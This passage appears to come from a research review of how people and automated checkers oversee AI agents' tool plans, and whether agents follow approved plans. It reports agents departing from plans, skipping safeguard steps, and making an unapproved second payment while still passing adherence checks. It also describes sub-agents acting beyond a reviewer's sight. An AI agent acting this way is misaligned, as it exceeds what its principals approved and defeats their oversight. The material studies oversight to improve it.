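That false-alarm rate would cause trouble in ordinary use, where unsafe plans are much rarer than in the benchmark. If 100 out of 10,000 plans were unsafe, the system would, at these rates, flag 92 of them along with about 1,090 of the 9,900 safe plans. Only about one warning in thirteen would be correct, and the person handling them might soon start to dismiss them.

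These benchmarks also test for danger rather than planning mistakes. Two of them, R-Judge and ASSEBench, consist of records of agents' interactions, and the ASSEBench records include the consequences of the actions, which a reviewer of a plan wouldn't have. The third, AgentHarm, contains harmful and harmless requests, so the problem lies in what the user wants rather than in the plan. A high score on these benchmarks doesn't show that EVOLVE would notice a missing backup or a duplicate payment.

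Two smaller tests were closer to plan review. Yang and colleagues wrote 45 scenarios for a simulated household robot, and EVOLVE detected the risks in its action sequences with 93.3% accuracy. They also demonstrated the system on a real robot arm that had to move a knife along a path blocked by a wooden cube. EVOLVE detected the possible collision and added a step to clear the cube first. This is a fault in the sequence, since moving the knife along that path is safe once the cube is gone. But this was a single demonstration, and the researchers had set up the hazard.

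### Which reviewer suits which fault

The table below compares people with programs that apply written rules. The entries for people come mostly from the small studies of finished runs, so they are only a rough guide to how people would review tool plans.

| Fault | Person | Program with written rules |
|---|---|---|
| The plan leaves out something the user asked for | Often misses it in prose, may see it in a graph | Finds it only if a rule requires the call |
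| A result goes to the wrong destination | Likely to find it in a graph | Finds it if its labels or rules cover the destination |
| A call doesn't use a result that it needs | Often misses it, even in a graph | Finds it if a rule requires the dependency |
| A required approval is missing | Not tested in these studies | Finds it if there is a rule, as CaMeLoT did |
| The request doesn't match what the user meant | May find it, if the person knows the real aim | Can't find it from the request alone |
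| A tool returns false information during the run | Can't find it in the plan | Can't identify it in advance, but can reject any plan that relies on untrusted data |

On this evidence, a firm should have a program check dependencies and data flows, and ask the person whether the plan does what they wanted. Language-model judges might find faults that both the program and the person would miss, but EVOLVE's results on dangerous behaviour aren't enough to show which ones.

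### An experiment with real call graphs

None of these studies had people review real tool plans with planted faults before the plans ran. He and colleagues used plans in prose, and the other three studies used finished work. An experiment to fill this gap would need mostly sound plans, to measure false alarms and the effect of long stretches without a fault. The faults should appear in both risky and routine tasks. Participants should also have to point out the fault, because someone can reject a bad plan for the wrong reason.

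A study comparing how well reviewers find faults with two different displays would need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose reviewers detect 40% of faults with one display and 60% with the other. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of that size, by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 97 independent judgements of faulty plans for each display. If each person reviewed 20 plans, two of them faulty, that would mean at least 49 people per display, and somewhat more because two judgements by one person aren't fully independent.

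One group could read the plans as prose and another as call graphs. A third could see the graphs and the verdict of an automatic checker that missed some of the planted faults. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether a "passed" verdict from the checker makes people less likely to find the faults it missed.

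## Do agents carry out the plan that was approved?

Approving an advisory plan protects the user only if the agent then follows it. Some experienced developers assume it will. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly in their jobs, for about an hour each, in July and August 2025. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, then grouped the answers by theme.

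Five of the 17 developers treated the plan as an accurate account of the agent's work, so they could read it instead of the code. One of them said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." Another, who had complained that agents make a technical decision and forget it hours later, had started writing detailed specifications and task lists for the agent to follow. An agent could forget a plan in the same way.

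Other participants were more cautious. One said that agents sometimes follow instructions and sometimes go off "on a tangent", and another read and approved every line of code. The interviews don't show how common each habit is, because the sample was small and consisted of heavy users. Twelve of them were from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't test whether the agents had followed their plans.

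### How closely coding agents follow a standard plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on real bug reports. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a plan with four phases:

1. **Navigate.** Find and read the relevant code.
2. **Reproduce.** Write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. **Patch.** Change the code to fix the bug.
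4. **Validate.** Run tests to check the fix.

This plan is advisory and the same for every bug. No user approved it, so the study measures how well agents follow a general instruction, which may differ from how well they follow a plan the user has just accepted.

The researchers used four models and eight variations of the instructions. Besides the standard plan, they tried no plan at all, plans with a phase removed or added, a plan with the patch before the reproduction, and the standard plan with a reminder every five steps. Software labelled each action with its phase and scored the run:

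```
coverage  =  planned phases that appear in the run  /  phases in the plan

order     =  most phases whose first appearances follow the planned order
             /  phases in the plan

fidelity  =  phases in the plan  /  different phases in the plan and run combined

score     =  (coverage x order x fidelity)^(1/3)
```

In one of the paper's examples, the agent wrote tests before looking through the code. It covered all four phases but only three in the planned order, which gives a score of 0.91. In another, the agent went straight from navigation to a patch and submitted it. Its coverage and order were both one-half, which gives a score of 0.63.

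The paper reports average scores, not the share of runs that broke the plan. The table shows the averages for runs with reminders. Without reminders, DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan less closely, and the other models' overall scores were similar.

| Model | Coverage, bug fixed | Coverage, bug not fixed | Score, bug fixed | Score, bug not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
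| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Even when they fixed the bug, three of the four models left out between a fifth and two-fifths of the planned phases on average. Some of these omissions were probably sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

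Devstral-small's high coverage may come more from its training than from following the plan. When the researchers removed the plan, it still went through the same four phases in most runs. When they told it to patch before reproducing the bug, it still tended to reproduce the bug first. A reviewer who asks for an unusual order, or removes a step the model usually takes, therefore can't expect it to follow the plan as closely.

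Reminders raised the success rate of all four models, although adherence improved only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues suggest that reminders stop agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. On 31 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, adherence was 13% lower on average, and many runs alternated between navigation and patching without reaching validation.

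### When following the plan does harm

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents do worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it submitted wrong patches that it would otherwise have caught and corrected. The researchers suggest that some models build the plan into their reasoning, so their reasoning also omits any step the plan leaves out.

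The effect varied by model, however. DeepSeek-V3 performed only slightly worse without the validation phase. DeepSeek-R1 performed much worse under the shortened plans, partly because it wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs when the reproduction phase was removed, which caused repeated errors and ended the runs early.

Even the complete plan sometimes caused failures. In 31 cases, counting each model separately, the agent failed all three times with the standard plan but succeeded without a plan. This was usually because the plan required a reproduction test, the model wrote an incorrect one, and the agent kept changing its patch to satisfy it. The researchers warn that some of the successes without a plan may come from solutions the models had seen in training.

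### How often agents keep to plans they wrote themselves

Oota and colleagues tested plans that the model writes for each task, which is closer to what a user would approve. The model first chooses one of four planning modes:

- **Predefined:** a fixed list of steps with no replanning.
- **Sequential:** a list whose remaining steps can change after each result.
- **Hierarchical:** a set of subgoals that a coordinating model hands to workers.
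- **Search:** several alternative plans, which the system runs separately before choosing the best outcome.

In the advisory version of the experiment, a rule-based checker compares the plan with the ReAct loop's actions. A run passes only if the agent carries out every checkable step in the declared order, but it may take other actions in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

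| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household game) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (website tasks) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper summarises the first three rows as "22–45%", which overlooks Gemma's 12.1% on bug fixing.

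Agents kept to longer plans much less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight to ten. Some decline is inevitable because a plan counts as kept only if the agent carries out every step. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete 41% of four-step plans, 26% of six-step plans and 17% of eight-step plans. The observed drop is steeper, perhaps partly because each run was limited to 24 actions and some agents may have reached the limit before finishing.

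These percentages are also uncertain because people disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two annotators independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and gave the same verdict on 71. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.35. The checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

The checker also doesn't allow for valid replanning. If a result makes a planned step unnecessary and the agent skips it, the run still fails.

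Oota and colleagues report a separate adherence score, the percentage of planned steps an agent completes within the action limit, for the versions in which software enforces the planning mode. On ALFWorld, the predefined executor completed 86% to 93% of its steps and the hierarchical one 79% to 85%. The sequential executor completed 100% with all three models but solved only 55% to 66% of the tasks.

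The paper attributes the perfect score to short plans of about four steps. But the sequential executor can rewrite its remaining steps. If the score uses the rewritten plan, an agent could reach 100% without doing what a reviewer originally approved.

The developers who judged an agent's work by its plan also assumed that a good plan leads to a good result. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 and compared the ratings with task success. For advisory plans, the correlation was between −0.05 and 0.10, so the ratings barely predicted success. However, most plans scored close to the maximum, which left little variation to correlate with success.

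### Scoring the plan and the adherence separately

An agent can follow a bad plan perfectly or depart from a good one, so a single score may not show what went wrong. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses separate language-model judges for different parts of a run. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action. The plan-quality judge checks whether the plan suits the goal and the available tools. The plan-adherence judge checks whether the agent's actions match the plan, regardless of the plan's quality.

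The researchers applied this to 117 runs of an open-source research agent, in which other experts had already recorded 570 errors. They classified 126 of the errors as adherence failures and 31 as plan faults, though an error could belong to several categories. Of the adherence failures, 93 had a high impact, compared with 10 of the plan faults. For this agent, a reviewer who found every fault in every plan would have caught only about 5% of the recorded errors.

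The next table compares the two judges with human annotators on the 59 runs set aside for testing.

| Measure | Plan quality | Plan adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the human on a three-level scale | 69.5% | 86.4% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa with human scores | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Recorded errors that the judge caught | 71.4% | 89.2% |
| Judge's warnings that matched a recorded error | 37.0% | 52.3% |

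The adherence judge did better on every measure. Comparing actions with a plan may be easier for a model than deciding whether the plan is good. The plan-quality figures are less certain because the test runs contained only 14 plan-quality errors. The last row probably understates the performance of both judges, because the researchers found real errors that the original experts had missed.

Agreement on adherence was much higher here than in Oota and colleagues' test. The procedure may explain part of the difference. For the scores behind the first two rows, one person rated each run and a second checked the ratings, so they had fewer chances to disagree than independent annotators would. The judges' instructions also included examples from the same collection of runs.

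### An extra search and a second payment

A good adherence judge can still miss what matters to the owner of the firm. Suppose the owner has approved the four calls in the Acme plan: search the mail, extract the details, pay, and email the accountant. The table shows how five possible runs score on three measures of adherence. The simple count is the number of extra and missing calls. The other two measures are Liu and colleagues' formula, with each type of call treated as a phase, and Oota and colleagues' pass rule. Both were designed for other tasks, so this is only an illustration.

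| What the agent does | Simple count | Liu and colleagues' score | Oota and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the four calls as planned | 0 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Searches the mail twice | 1 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Pays the invoice twice | 1 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Pays a forger's account with the planned call | 0 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Sees an unfamiliar account, asks the owner and waits | 3 | 0.58 | Fail |

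The extra search and the second payment count the same on all three measures, although the search wastes a second and the payment could cost the firm 1,840 euros. Repetition doesn't change the formula's result, which depends only on which phases appear and when each first appears. Extra actions don't affect the result under the pass rule. The agent that stopped to ask about the account scores worst, because it left out two planned calls and added one that wasn't in the plan.

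Jia and colleagues' adherence judge reads the whole run, so it might flag a second payment. But if the agent revises its plan, the judge compares its actions with the revised plan. Suppose the bank's reply times out, and the agent writes a new plan to pay again and then does so. Its actions match the new plan. The plan-quality judge would examine the revision, but it is instructed to check whether the new plan is a logical and necessary response to the problem, and retrying after a timeout might appear to be one. Neither judge is required to check whether the owner agreed to a second payment.

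### Justified adaptation and unapproved action

To judge a departure from the plan, a reviewer needs to know whether the agent had a good reason for it and whether the approval covered it. If the owner has allowed several searches but only one payment, repeating a failed search is a justified adaptation, but paying again after a timeout is an unapproved action. The timeout may be a good reason to ask for permission to pay again. The re-approval rule for revised plans also depends on the approved limits, not on the agent's reasons.

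Omissions need a similar distinction. When GPT-5 mini skips a reproduction test for an obvious bug, it may save time and do no harm. But if a developer approved the plan because it included that test, the agent has removed a safeguard. In the Acme task, an agent that skipped a planned check of the account number could send the money to a forger without making any call outside the plan.

Following a bad plan exactly doesn't make up for its errors. If the planner wrote the wrong month in the mail search, it would be better for the agent to notice the mismatch and stop.

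An adherence report would be more useful if it listed unapproved actions and skipped safeguards separately from harmless changes. Otherwise, an agent could make several unapproved payments and still have a high average score over thousands of routine calls.

### What a binding executor settles

A binding executor removes the need to trust the agent to follow the list of calls, as long as the executor doesn't retry a payment by itself. Oota and colleagues didn't run their checker on the enforced versions because the executors' records establish the order of the steps. The guarantee therefore holds only if the executor works correctly.

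Enforcing a fixed plan had mixed effects on success in their experiment. The predefined executor solved 52% to 56% of ALFWorld tasks, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 54% when the ReAct loop received a plan as advice. On WebArena, the predefined executor did worse with two of the three models. The gain on ALFWorld that the paper highlights, from 48% to 92%, came from the search mode, which can run up to four plans and resets the environment for each one, as a firm can't do with its bank account.

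A binding plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes. The predefined executor completed every planned step in only 54% to 73% of ALFWorld tasks. If the Acme agent stopped after the third call, the firm would have paid, but the accountant wouldn't have the receipt.

A binding plan also does not ensure that the argument values are right. In He and colleagues' study, wrong arguments caused nearly half of the 235 failures under good plans. Jia and colleagues score tool calling separately from plan adherence because an agent can make the planned call with a bad argument. Of the 570 errors in their data, 257 involved tool calling, twice as many as involved adherence.

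A binding plan prevents unapproved replanning, but not the other four ways a run can depart from what a reviewer expected. It offers particularly little protection when a step is itself an agent. In the research system that Jia and colleagues studied, a manager agent writes a high-level plan and hands parts of it to a search agent. The search agent writes its own plan, takes up to four steps, revises the plan and continues until it has an answer. A reviewer who approved the manager's plan would not have seen the search agent's plans, and making the manager's plan binding would not restrict them.

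The same could happen in the Acme task if the second call went to an agent told to "resolve any problems with the invoice". If that agent had the payment tool, it could pay the invoice before the planned payment, and the main executor would still record four approved calls in the right order. To prevent this, the firm would have to give the second agent only tools for reading documents, or make it follow a binding plan of its own.
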